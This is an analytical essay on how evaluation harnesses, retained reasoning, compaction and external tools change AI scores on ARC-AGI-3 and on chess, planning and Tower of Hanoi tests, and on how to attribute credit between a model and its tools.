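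### How the test works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge hardly helps.

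Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had not seen the game before and got one attempt, which typically took about seven minutes. For each level, ARC Prize uses roughly the median number of actions, among the people who completed it, as the human baseline. An AI's score for the level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

where *h* is the baseline and *a* is the number of actions the AI took. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions. If people need 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. In practice ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times as many actions as people need, so the lowest score for a finished level in an official test is about 4%.

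Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that plays the first three levels as efficiently as people do and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

A score of 100% is much better than the average tester managed. The baseline for a level leaves out everyone who failed to finish it, and OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%.

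ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it has to send to the companies' servers, and keeps another 55 for its competition. Outside researchers can use only the public games, and ARC Prize doesn't normally check their scores.

### From 0.5% to 30% in four months

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it based its official scores on models with only the minimum harness needed to play. It told each model in the prompt that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. On the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

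ARC Prize excluded harnesses because of how they performed in a test. It had hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

ARC Prize concluded that the model could perceive the games and act in them through the ordinary interface, so its 0% on TR87 must have had some other cause. That seems right. ARC Prize also concluded that a specially engineered harness doesn't carry over from games its builders have seen to games they haven't. This example is poor evidence for that, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, and the harness helped enormously with one and not at all with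 the other.

ARC Prize also called the help a "handcrafted strategy", although it described the Duke harness as mostly managing memory. Each view of a game has 4,096 cells, so a plain record of past turns soon fills the model's context window. The harness let the model search that record by writing Python code.

Official scores then rose without any such harness. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% about a month later, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on July 9, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize attributed this to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

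The test changed slightly during this period. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to write down any information to carry forward. This may have raised scores a little, but it can't explain why Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, since both models were tested after the change.

### What the official harness discarded

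GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI looked through its attempts and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

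OpenAI replaced both features with retained reasoning and compaction (summarising old turns instead of dropping them), the settings its own products use. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI measured this itself and reported only the combined effect of the two settings.

ARC Prize defended its generic harness as the fairer way to compare models. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the two sides disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface had. If it had, the official comparison was less fair than it looked.

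That same month, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, introduced Schema, a much more elaborate harness that got far higher scores. Schema makes a model investigate a game as a physicist would. The model has to decide which parts of the grid are objects, write the rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99%.

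The same model scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35% on the same 25 games. The last figure is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, with Sol at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. If a model has an even chance of scoring 100 or 0 on a game, keeping the better of two runs raises its expected score from 50 to 75. Even so, reruns are unlikely to account for most of the 57-point difference between the last two scores, so Schema gave Sol something that memory alone had not.

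None of these public scores reliably predicts a semi-private one, and ARC Prize's own documents conflict on which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the public set "materially easier" than the private one. ARC Prize's later *Official Testing Policy* says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so models should score higher on the semi-private games. Sol's scores in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, support the earlier document. The policy may reflect results from stronger models, but it doesn't cite any. Which set is harder matters because the policy also treats a narrowing gap between the two sets as a possible sign that the semi-private games have leaked.

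### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. In the official Standard harness, the model kept only what it wrote in its visible replies. The new Provider Adapter used OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. The games and possible moves were the same in both.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
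|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but at any one setting the gap is at least 35 points. Each figure is from a single run, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little. (Every run also cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.)

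Extra reasoning made almost no difference to the score in the Provider Adapter, but in the Standard harness the score more than tripled between low and maximum effort. We would expect this pattern if Astra was using the extra reasoning in the Standard harness to rediscover what it had already worked out on earlier turns.

Oddly, the bottom row shows that Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model with its private reasoning switched off may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, the thinking would be private and the harness would delete it. If so, memory would explain this gap too.

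Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement for two months, and a change of harness can't explain it.

Better memory alone can't explain Astra's 99.9% either, because memory is of little use to a model that can't work out the rules of a game. Sol had scored only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, though on the public games. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists an earlier, unverified score of 5.2% on the public games, from May, for a harness that had both memory and tools for running code.

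The two scores also do not show how OpenAI prepared Astra. If OpenAI had trained the model on thousands of similar games, both scores would presumably be higher, and the difference between them would not reveal that training.

### General settings and harnesses made for the test

ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard score compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its company designed for it. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. In its testing policy, it promises to label every result with the harness used, but its summary page, *Results*, gives one unlabelled score per model, which for Astra is the higher of the two.

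The change is smaller than it looks. In *ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet and his colleagues ruled out help made for these games but accepted whatever a company ran behind its general-purpose interface, even tools that ARC Prize couldn't see. Retained reasoning and compaction are general settings by this standard, because OpenAI uses them for ordinary conversations and programming. The standard would exclude Schema because it is a harness made for the test.

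One weakness of this line is that it partly depends on where the software runs. The same memory feature could count as part of the model on OpenAI's servers and as a harness on a tester's computer. The four questions about who supplied the help, what it contains, when its makers finished it and where else it is useful don't depend on where the software runs.

| Harness | Who supplied it | Knowledge of the games | Finished before its makers knew the games | Useful for other tasks |
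|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider Adapter | Mainly the model's company | None | Mostly | Yes, any long task |
| Duke harness | Outside researchers | Apparently little | Yes, except for three games | Probably |
| Schema | Outside researchers | A method for finding the rules | Probably not | Where a program can model the situation |
| Replay of human moves | ARC Prize | Complete solutions | No | No |

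"Mostly" is needed because OpenAI proposed the two settings for this test only after seeing a bad score. Choosing settings after seeing the results is a mild form of special preparation. It would be more worrying if OpenAI had tried fifty settings and reported the best two, but these two were already in its products.

Schema is the hardest case. It contains no game's rules, so the model still has to discover them, and in that sense Schema doesn't supply the solution. But Zeng and colleagues decided to treat each game as a physical system and write its laws as a program, whereas human test-takers had to think of an approach themselves. A high score with Schema is therefore good evidence that the model can carry out an investigation, but weaker evidence that it would know how to start one.

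### Taking the gap apart

OpenAI changed two settings at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, separated their effects and also ran a simpler experiment on what happens when a model loses information.

In the simpler experiment, a model learned a fact early in a long task and needed it near the end to pick the right answer from ten options. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model from OpenAI, was right every time when it could see the full history. When the harness had dropped the early turns but the model could look the fact up again, it did, and was still right every time. If it also couldn't look the fact up, it was right 7.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 also succeeded every time when it could look the fact up, and never when it couldn't.

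As expected, the model couldn't use a fact that was gone, but forgetting did no harm when it could look the fact up again. In ARC-AGI-3, a model can always look at the current grid, but it can't look up its conclusion from forty moves ago about what a red square does. It has to find out again, and every move it uses to do so lowers its score.

Lencevicius then tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games, starting with the Standard harness and changing one part at a time. (Lencevicius's version was close to the official one but not identical.)

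| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Replacing dropped turns with summaries closed 86% of the gap between the two official harnesses, even though the model never saw its earlier private reasoning. The model wrote the summaries itself, so they contained no outside knowledge of the games. Removing the invitation to take notes erased about half of that gain, but keeping the private reasoning more than made up the loss. Apparently the model needed some lasting record of its conclusions, and the form of that record, whether summary, notes or original reasoning, mattered less.

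The evidence is thin, as Lencevicius admits. Each average covers only four games, with one counted run per game, and Lencevicius chose games where the two harnesses were already known to differ a lot. In one game, two runs in the same Standard harness scored 58 and 18. In another configuration, counting an earlier run instead of its replacement would raise the third row's average from 36.3 to 49.7. The main conclusion probably holds because the first row is so far below the others, but the exact shares could easily change.

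ARC Prize's published runs of the same model, on all 25 public games, fit this account. In the Standard harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash cleared 39 of the 47 early levels it reached (levels 1 and 2) and 15 of the 26 late ones (level 4 onwards). In the Provider Adapter, it cleared 47 of 50 early levels and 63 of 75 late ones. A model with a poor memory should do worst on late levels, which depend on lessons from earlier ones. But late levels are also harder, and Lencevicius warns that we can't tell from these numbers whether the Provider Adapter's advantage grows as a game goes on.

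### What the remaining gap shows

By November, several companies' models had nearly perfect scores in the Provider Adapter but were still well short of that in the Standard harness. ARC Prize released the Standard scores in December, and Faisal gives them below.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
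| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

(Fable's 97.7% is from the results page that doesn't label harnesses, but it is presumably from the Provider Adapter, since Faisal gives its Standard score as 81.2%.)

The Provider Adapter scores show that these models can work out the rules and goals of almost all the games. They score lower in the Standard harness, where anything they don't write down disappears, because they do not reliably write down what they will need later.

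Whether that counts against their generality depends partly on the comparison with people. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give people and AI the same test, but the human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next. A person who forgot their thoughts after each move and had only their own brief notes would probably play badly too, and nobody would conclude that they couldn't understand the game. In this respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the human testers' conditions.

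ARC Prize can reply that the Provider Adapter makes up for the models' inability to form lasting memories. People form them without any outside program, and Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count compaction as another way of compensating for that inability. The games are also short enough for summaries to work well. A job that lasts for months would need far more summarising, and small losses of information would add up.

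Both points seem right to me, and they concern different abilities.

The Standard harness measures something useful, because a model that keeps good notes can hand work over to another model or a person, and can recover if its session ends unexpectedly. It also separates the three models in the table, which score within 3 points of one another in the Provider Adapter but are spread over 31 points in the Standard harness. But the Standard score partly measures how familiar the conditions are, since OpenAI's models have had little need to learn to work without their earlier reasoning. Training a model briefly on note-taking in unrelated tasks and testing it again in the Standard harness could show whether the skill is missing or merely unpractised.

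### Whether harness ideas move into the models

The record since March only partly supports ARC Prize's prediction that good harness ideas will move into the models.

Retained reasoning and compaction are doubtful confirmation. They were in OpenAI's products before the dispute, so they did not start as outside research on this test. They also haven't moved into the model's weights, since another program still has to store the reasoning and ask for a summary when the context window fills up. If models had fully taken over this work, they would score the same in both harnesses. For OpenAI's best model, the gap shrank from 37 points in September to 30 in November. But the higher score, 99.9%, could hardly rise, so almost any improvement in the Standard harness score would have narrowed the gap.

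The notes that models write are better evidence. Schema instructs a model to turn a game into explicit rules. The Standard harness gives no such instruction, but Astra still recorded objects, coordinates and planned moves in a compact, code-like shorthand that it invented for each game. Opus 5 had also begun translating games into algebra. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote its own game-specific software. These models now do much of what Schema's builders had to tell earlier ones to do. That doesn't prove the idea came from harness research, since better general reasoning might lead a model to the same method.

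Results from ARC Prize's 2026 competition, in which models had to run offline on limited hardware, suggest the same thing. An early prize went to the Duck, a deliberately simple harness from a team called Tufa Labs. ARC Prize reports that hand-crafted tools made the Duck worse, and that Tufa Labs credited its gains to better models and to letting the model see images. Lencevicius mentions another competitor who added features to a Duck-based harness one at a time and found that almost none helped.

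Like the Standard harness, the Duck drops its oldest messages when the context fills up, but it carries a structured note from turn to turn, with sections for how the game works, what the goal seems to be and which questions are still open. Frieder's system similarly kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Neither harness contains the solution to any game, though the headings in the Duck's note give the model some guidance about what to look for.

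Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The winning score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's in the Standard harness, which suggests that a freely available model with a well-designed memory can do about as well as a leading model without one. The two played different sets of games, so the scores don't show that Tufa Labs had the better system.

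A stronger version of the prediction is that models can build good harnesses for themselves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found clear benefits from letting a harness revise its memory, or both its memory and its tools, while Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra played the 25 public games. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) used a harder test, in which models developed harnesses on some games and the harnesses were then scored on others. The models built working harnesses, but progress on the development games often overstated the improvement, and some harnesses did worse on the new games than the ones they replaced. Of 18 final harnesses that were cheaper to run, only five gained more than 5 points on the new games. ARC Prize worries that human engineers build for the games they have seen, and the same worry applies to models.

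## When an external engine does the work, what has the model shown?

A memory feature leaves the problem-solving to the model, but an external engine can do some or all of it. What a good score shows about the model depends on how the two divide the work. The engine may solve the whole task while the model relays the answer, or it may only check answers the model proposes. The model may state the problem, for instance as a set of equations, for a general solver to solve. Or the model may write the tool itself, with no outside help except a computer that runs programs.

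A model that relays an engine's answers has shown that it can pick a suitable tool and call it correctly. If it proposes answers for an engine to check, it must be able to find a good one at least occasionally. Stating a problem correctly for an engine to solve requires understanding the problem, but not necessarily knowing how to solve it. Writing a tool that works also requires knowing a method for solving the problem.

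### Chess alone, after training and with search

Most language models play chess badly without help. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models, each in 30 games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. The models could ask for the board and a list of legal moves on every turn, yet most could not reliably win. Models without reasoning training won 0.7% of their games on average, and lost 72% through errors in following instructions, such as repeatedly sending an invalid action. Reasoning models won 45%. Against a chess engine, OpenAI's o3 at low effort earned a rating of about 758, slightly better than an average player on Chess.com.

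These results partly reflect how the models were tested. The models saw no record of earlier moves, and Kolasani and colleagues found that changing the prompt format changed the results a lot. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimated rating of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model than o3. That rating and o3's come from different opponents and conditions, and the older model may have seen more chess in training.

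Newer models can play whole games without a list of legal moves. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament among 11 leading models of February 2026, with no tools and 40 games for each pair. A model that sent an illegal move learned only that the move was invalid, and had three more tries. Gemini 3 Pro came first, 1,325 rating points above last-placed DeepSeek V3.2. (The scale starts at the weakest model, so these aren't human ratings.) Gemini averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, so it played at least four games in five without any. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game, mostly in the later stages, where memorised openings no longer help.

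Even unaided skill at chess was a poor guide to skill at other games. When nearly the same group of models played poker, Gemini 3 Pro lost money, while Claude Opus 4.5, rated more than 1,000 points lower at chess, made money.

Training on chess games produces much stronger players. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* estimates a rating of 2630 for a Llama language model trained this way, higher than about 90% of human grandmasters. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a model with 2.7 billion weights trained only on board games written as text. For chess, the training data included the engine Stockfish's estimates of how likely each move was to win. The finished model can't hold a conversation, but it plays without Stockfish, keeping track of the board, listing the legal moves and estimating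 each one's chance of winning. Practically none of the positions it met in testing between moves 20 and 50 were in its training data, so it wasn't just looking up answers.

Schultz and colleagues also gave the model two ways to look ahead. In external search, a separate program explores possible continuations, using the model at each step to supply the legal moves, the resulting position and the chances of winning. In internal search, the model is trained further to write out a tree of continuations in a single reply and then choose a move. Both methods improved the model's play. The results for external search show roughly how much the model and the search program each contribute.

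| System | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| Search program with random play, no language model | 805 |
| Language model alone | 2923 |
| Both, with 100 simulations per move | 2988 |
| Both, with 2,000 simulations per move | 3209 |
| Stockfish at the highest level tested | 3474 |

Nearly all the chess skill is in the model rather than the external search program. With 100 simulations, adding the search program to the model raises its rating by 65 points, while adding the model to the search program raises the program's rating by 2,183. Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings with search are inexact, because those systems are too slow for the fast games on which the scale depends.

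With Stockfish attached, the credit would belong to Stockfish. Like the person with the hidden earpiece, a model that only relayed Stockfish's moves would play at a rating of about 3474, however weak it was alone.

### An engine that only checks

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has argued that language models can't plan by themselves but are a good source of ideas for plans. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a design based on this view. The model proposes a plan, and separate programs called critics check it for faults. One critic might check that every step is possible, and another that the plan stays within a budget. The model uses their feedback to revise the plan until every critic accepts it. If the critics are sound, meaning that they never accept a bad plan, any plan they all accept is correct, however unreliable the model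 is. The model can also translate plans into a form the critics can read, or help an expert describe the rules that the critics enforce.

Kambhampati doesn't think success in this arrangement shows that the model can plan. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes the model's answers as only potential solutions that something else still has to verify. This is harder to see when the critic is a person, because someone who knows the answer and keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be doing the planning. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that several works that claimed language models can plan either relied on people in this way or used tasks whose parts hardly interfere with one another.

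But a checker that only accepts or rejects plans can't produce one, so the plans must come from the model. Suppose a plan has ten steps with four options at each, and only one of the 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible plans works. Finding it takes 20 bits of information. If the model proposes the right plan once in 20 tries, the checker supplies log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, by identifying it, and the model supplies the other 15.7. With 60 tries, the model and checker together succeed about 95% of the time, while a random guesser with the same checker would almost certainly fail.

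The checker contributes more if it explains its rejections. If it identifies the first wrong step every time, even a random guesser that keeps track of the feedback will find the plan within 31 tries, because it can make at most three wrong choices at each of the ten steps. The plan then comes almost entirely from the checker's feedback. Real checkers usually provide more than a bare rejection but less than this. They can identify an impossible step, but may not detect that a possible step leads to a dead end. Reports of results obtained with a checker should therefore include what feedback the model received and how well random proposals would have done with the same feedback.

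Recent results weaken the claim that language models can't plan alone. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that OpenAI's o1 was much better than earlier models at puzzles and decision-making tasks. In the paper's own tests, DeepSeek-R1 had no checker, but its accuracy at rearranging stacks of blocks, a classic planning puzzle, did not collapse until there were 30 blocks. In 2026 ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, with its company's memory features and no outside critic, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. That would be hard to do in unfamiliar games without planning, because although the games give feedback, each failed attempt adds to the action count.

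A sound checker is still useful when a model plans well, because the checker can guarantee that a particular plan is correct, which a high average score can't.

### The Tower of Hanoi, by hand and by program

The main experiments in *The Illusion of Thinking* led to a dispute about whether a model that can write a program for a puzzle can solve the puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

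Shojaee and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without tools. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near this size, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, so the models had trouble carrying out the steps, not only finding them.

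*BeyondBench* (2025) has an example of this kind of failure from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. With seven disks, it made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is smaller. It made 40 more moves and then wrote that all the disks had arrived, after about half the moves the puzzle requires.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models understood the solution but were unwilling or unable to write out such long lists. One had stopped partway with a remark about not making the answer too long. Lawsen instead asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens. The models usually wrote a correct program in under 5,000, though Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics.

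Lawsen also noticed that some of Apple's other puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger river puzzles in a revised version of their paper. They pointed out that the models had mostly failed on puzzles with three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

The length of the answer doesn't explain the failures at eight disks. The full solution takes about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate of ten per move, and the models could use up to 64,000. They also typically broke the rules for the first time at around move 40, which keeping the answer short wouldn't alone explain.

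Still, accuracy can collapse without a loss of understanding. A puzzle with *N* disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so a model that gets each move right with probability *q* solves the whole puzzle with probability *q* raised to that power. At 99% per move, that is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and practically zero for ten. A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the collapse, though, because Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

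Apple's result establishes that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure in text, even when they had the instructions. This limitation matters for work that the model can't hand over to a program. Lawsen's result establishes that failing to write out the moves didn't mean the models lacked the method. (All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the number of disks at which they failed is no guide to what current models can do.)

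Neither result shows that a model could work out the method for itself. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are so common that the models had probably seen many in training and could have recalled one. A better test would change the rules so that the familiar program fails. For example, if disks may move only between neighbouring pegs, the usual solution breaks the rules within two moves, and the shortest correct solution for eight disks takes 6,560 moves. That variant is also well known, so a newly invented rule would be better still.

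Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the students understand. This is a good reason to forbid software in that exam, but it doesn't show that an engineer who uses software can't do engineering. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools become informative when nobody knows a program that solves the problem and the model has to develop one.

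### Tools that a model writes during a game

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to meeting that condition, because the player has to discover each game's rules. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness from Duke University. Like the harness ARC Prize tested, it lets the model run Python code on a log of the game so far, which can grow to more than 300,000 lines. The prompt is about 30 lines long and doesn't tell the model to build a simulation of the game.

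GPT-5.5 built its own simulator for the game m0r0, in which the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. The model wrote code that predicted how each action would change the blocks' positions, and added rules as later levels introduced switches. It then used a standard search procedure to look for routes, some over 50 moves long. It scored 100% in all five runs with the log file, compared with an average of 34.2% without it.

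Claude Fable 5 also wrote a checker. On one level of another game, it replayed its recorded actions through its own simulation, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule it had got wrong. In Kambhampati's design, experts normally have to supply the critics' knowledge of the rules, but Claude Fable 5 worked out the rules itself from a record of what had happened in the game.

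Fox and colleagues also took tools away from GPT-5.5 to find out which ones mattered.

| What GPT-5.5 could do | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| Read the log file | 23.1% |
| Also search it for patterns | 27.2% |
| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files directly | 41.2% |

Python made the largest difference, but it contains no knowledge of the games. The model had to decide what to calculate, so it deserves most of the credit for the extra 11 points.

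Telling the model to write a simulation may not raise its score much. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a harness that, much like Schema, tells the model to do this. It has about 600 lines of instructions, plus programs for checking the simulation. Fox and colleagues calculate that GPT-5.5 scored 45.1% with this harness, against 41.2% with PRO-LONG, which used less than a fifth as many tokens. The 45.1% comes from a single attempt at each game, and PRO-LONG's average is uncertain by about 3.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

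ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG. For each game, Astra wrote its own set of tools, including programs to read the board, model the rules, search for moves and plan ahead. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program for finding a path, then wrote another for combat and a third for predicting the patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened. ARC Prize cautions that these results reflect the model and its tools together, since the human testers could not run code.

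That caution is fair for a comparison with people. But Astra had to discover how the patrols moved before it could write a program to predict them, so the tools are evidence of what it had worked out. It also scored nearly perfectly in the Provider Adapter, where ARC Prize gave it no such sandbox, so it didn't need the tools to do well. Most of these examples come from public games, which some of the models might have seen in training, so private games would be a stricter test.

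### When a stronger model writes the tool

If a different model writes the tools, the tools are evidence about the model that wrote them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build harnesses for weaker ones. The tests had 3,900 questions about what people in a story believe or want, such as where someone will look for an object that moved while they were out of the room. Each builder was given 195 sample questions with answers and could write any prompts, rules or programs before the weaker model took the full test. Of the 72 runs, 57 used GPT-5.4-mini as the weaker model and the rest used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

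| Harness for GPT-5.4-mini | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.8% |
| Built by GPT-5.4-mini itself | 66–71%, depending on the coding software |
| Average of all 57 runs | 76.3% |
| Best run, built by GPT-5.5 | 91.2% |
| Designed by people | 93.9% |

Every harness improved GPT-5.4-mini's score, and on average they put it well ahead of the larger GPT-5.4, which scored 61.9% without a harness. One possible explanation is that the small model could already understand other people's beliefs and only needed help to show it. Qian and colleagues partly agree, because they found that scores rose most where they had been lowest. They took this as a sign that the harnesses mainly recover ability the weaker model already has.

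The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the same pattern would appear if the harness produced every answer. If a program answers 90% of the questions correctly by itself, a model that scored 50% without it gains 40 points and a model that scored 80% gains only 10, whatever ability either model has.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the harnesses, rather than GPT-5.4-mini, often produced the answers. Many harnesses contained ordinary programs that answered questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini, and scores tended to be higher when programs answered a larger share of the questions (a correlation of 0.72). In one run, a harness by Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9% with programs answering essentially every question, so removing GPT-5.4-mini would hardly have changed the score. In the best run, programs answered 86% of the questions.

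Qian and colleagues recognise this elsewhere, concluding that "the builder performs the structural reasoning once" and leaves the weaker model the cases that rules can't handle. The harness that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself is much better evidence about GPT-5.4-mini, because that model produced the whole gain of 17 to 22 points. Even that gain may be narrow, because the builder had seen sample questions from the same four tests. Nearly all the harnesses first identified which test a question came from and then applied a method for that test, which doesn't help with a fifth test.

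### Testing by removal and replacement

The method from the earpiece example, replacing one part of a system at a time, applies to any engine. A tester can remove the engine, replace it with a weaker one, or change the task so that the engine no longer suits it.

In a hypothetical test, two models, A and B, each solve 95 of 100 chess puzzles with a strong engine. The tester then tests both models without the engine, and with a weaker one that solves only 50 of the puzzles by itself. Next, the tester adds a rule that neither engine is programmed to handle, which lets pawns also move sideways.

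| Condition | Engine alone | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong engine | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| No engine | | 20 | 60 |
| Weaker engine | 50 | 50 | 78 |
| New rule, strong engine | 10 | 10 | 55 |
| New rule, no engine, a place to run code | | 15 | 85 |

Model A always scores the same as the engine it uses, so it is only relaying the engine's moves. It relays them even when they are wrong under the new rule, and even when it could have done better alone.

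B makes better use of the weaker engine. Alone, B solves 60 puzzles and the engine solves 50. If their successes are unrelated, at least one of them finds the answer to 80 puzzles, since both fail on 20% (0.4 × 0.5). B scores 78 with the engine, so it nearly always recognises the right answer when either of them has found it. Under the new rule, B mostly ignores the engine's bad advice, and when it can run code, it writes a program that does better than B does unaided. The two models would look equally good from the top row alone.

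Removing the engine is the easiest of these changes to make, but the result can be misleading. A model in Lawsen's experiment would have had to write out 32,767 moves if no computer had run its program. It would almost certainly have failed, even though it had supplied everything specific to the puzzle. When the engine is a general tool such as Python, keeping the tool and replacing the model is more informative. If a weaker model does just as well with the same tool, the success is probably due to the tool.

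The best way to test for generality is to change the task, because this shows whether the model can cope when its preparation no longer fits. The new task must be one a capable person could still do, and the tester should keep it secret until the test so that the developer can't attach another engine to handle it.

The removal test shows where the work happens while the model is answering, but not where the model's knowledge came from. Google DeepMind's chess model passes easily, since it plays at a rating of about 2923 without an engine, but its weights encode what it learned from Stockfish's estimates. A new rule about pawns would probably expose that dependence, unless the model could learn the rule from a few examples.

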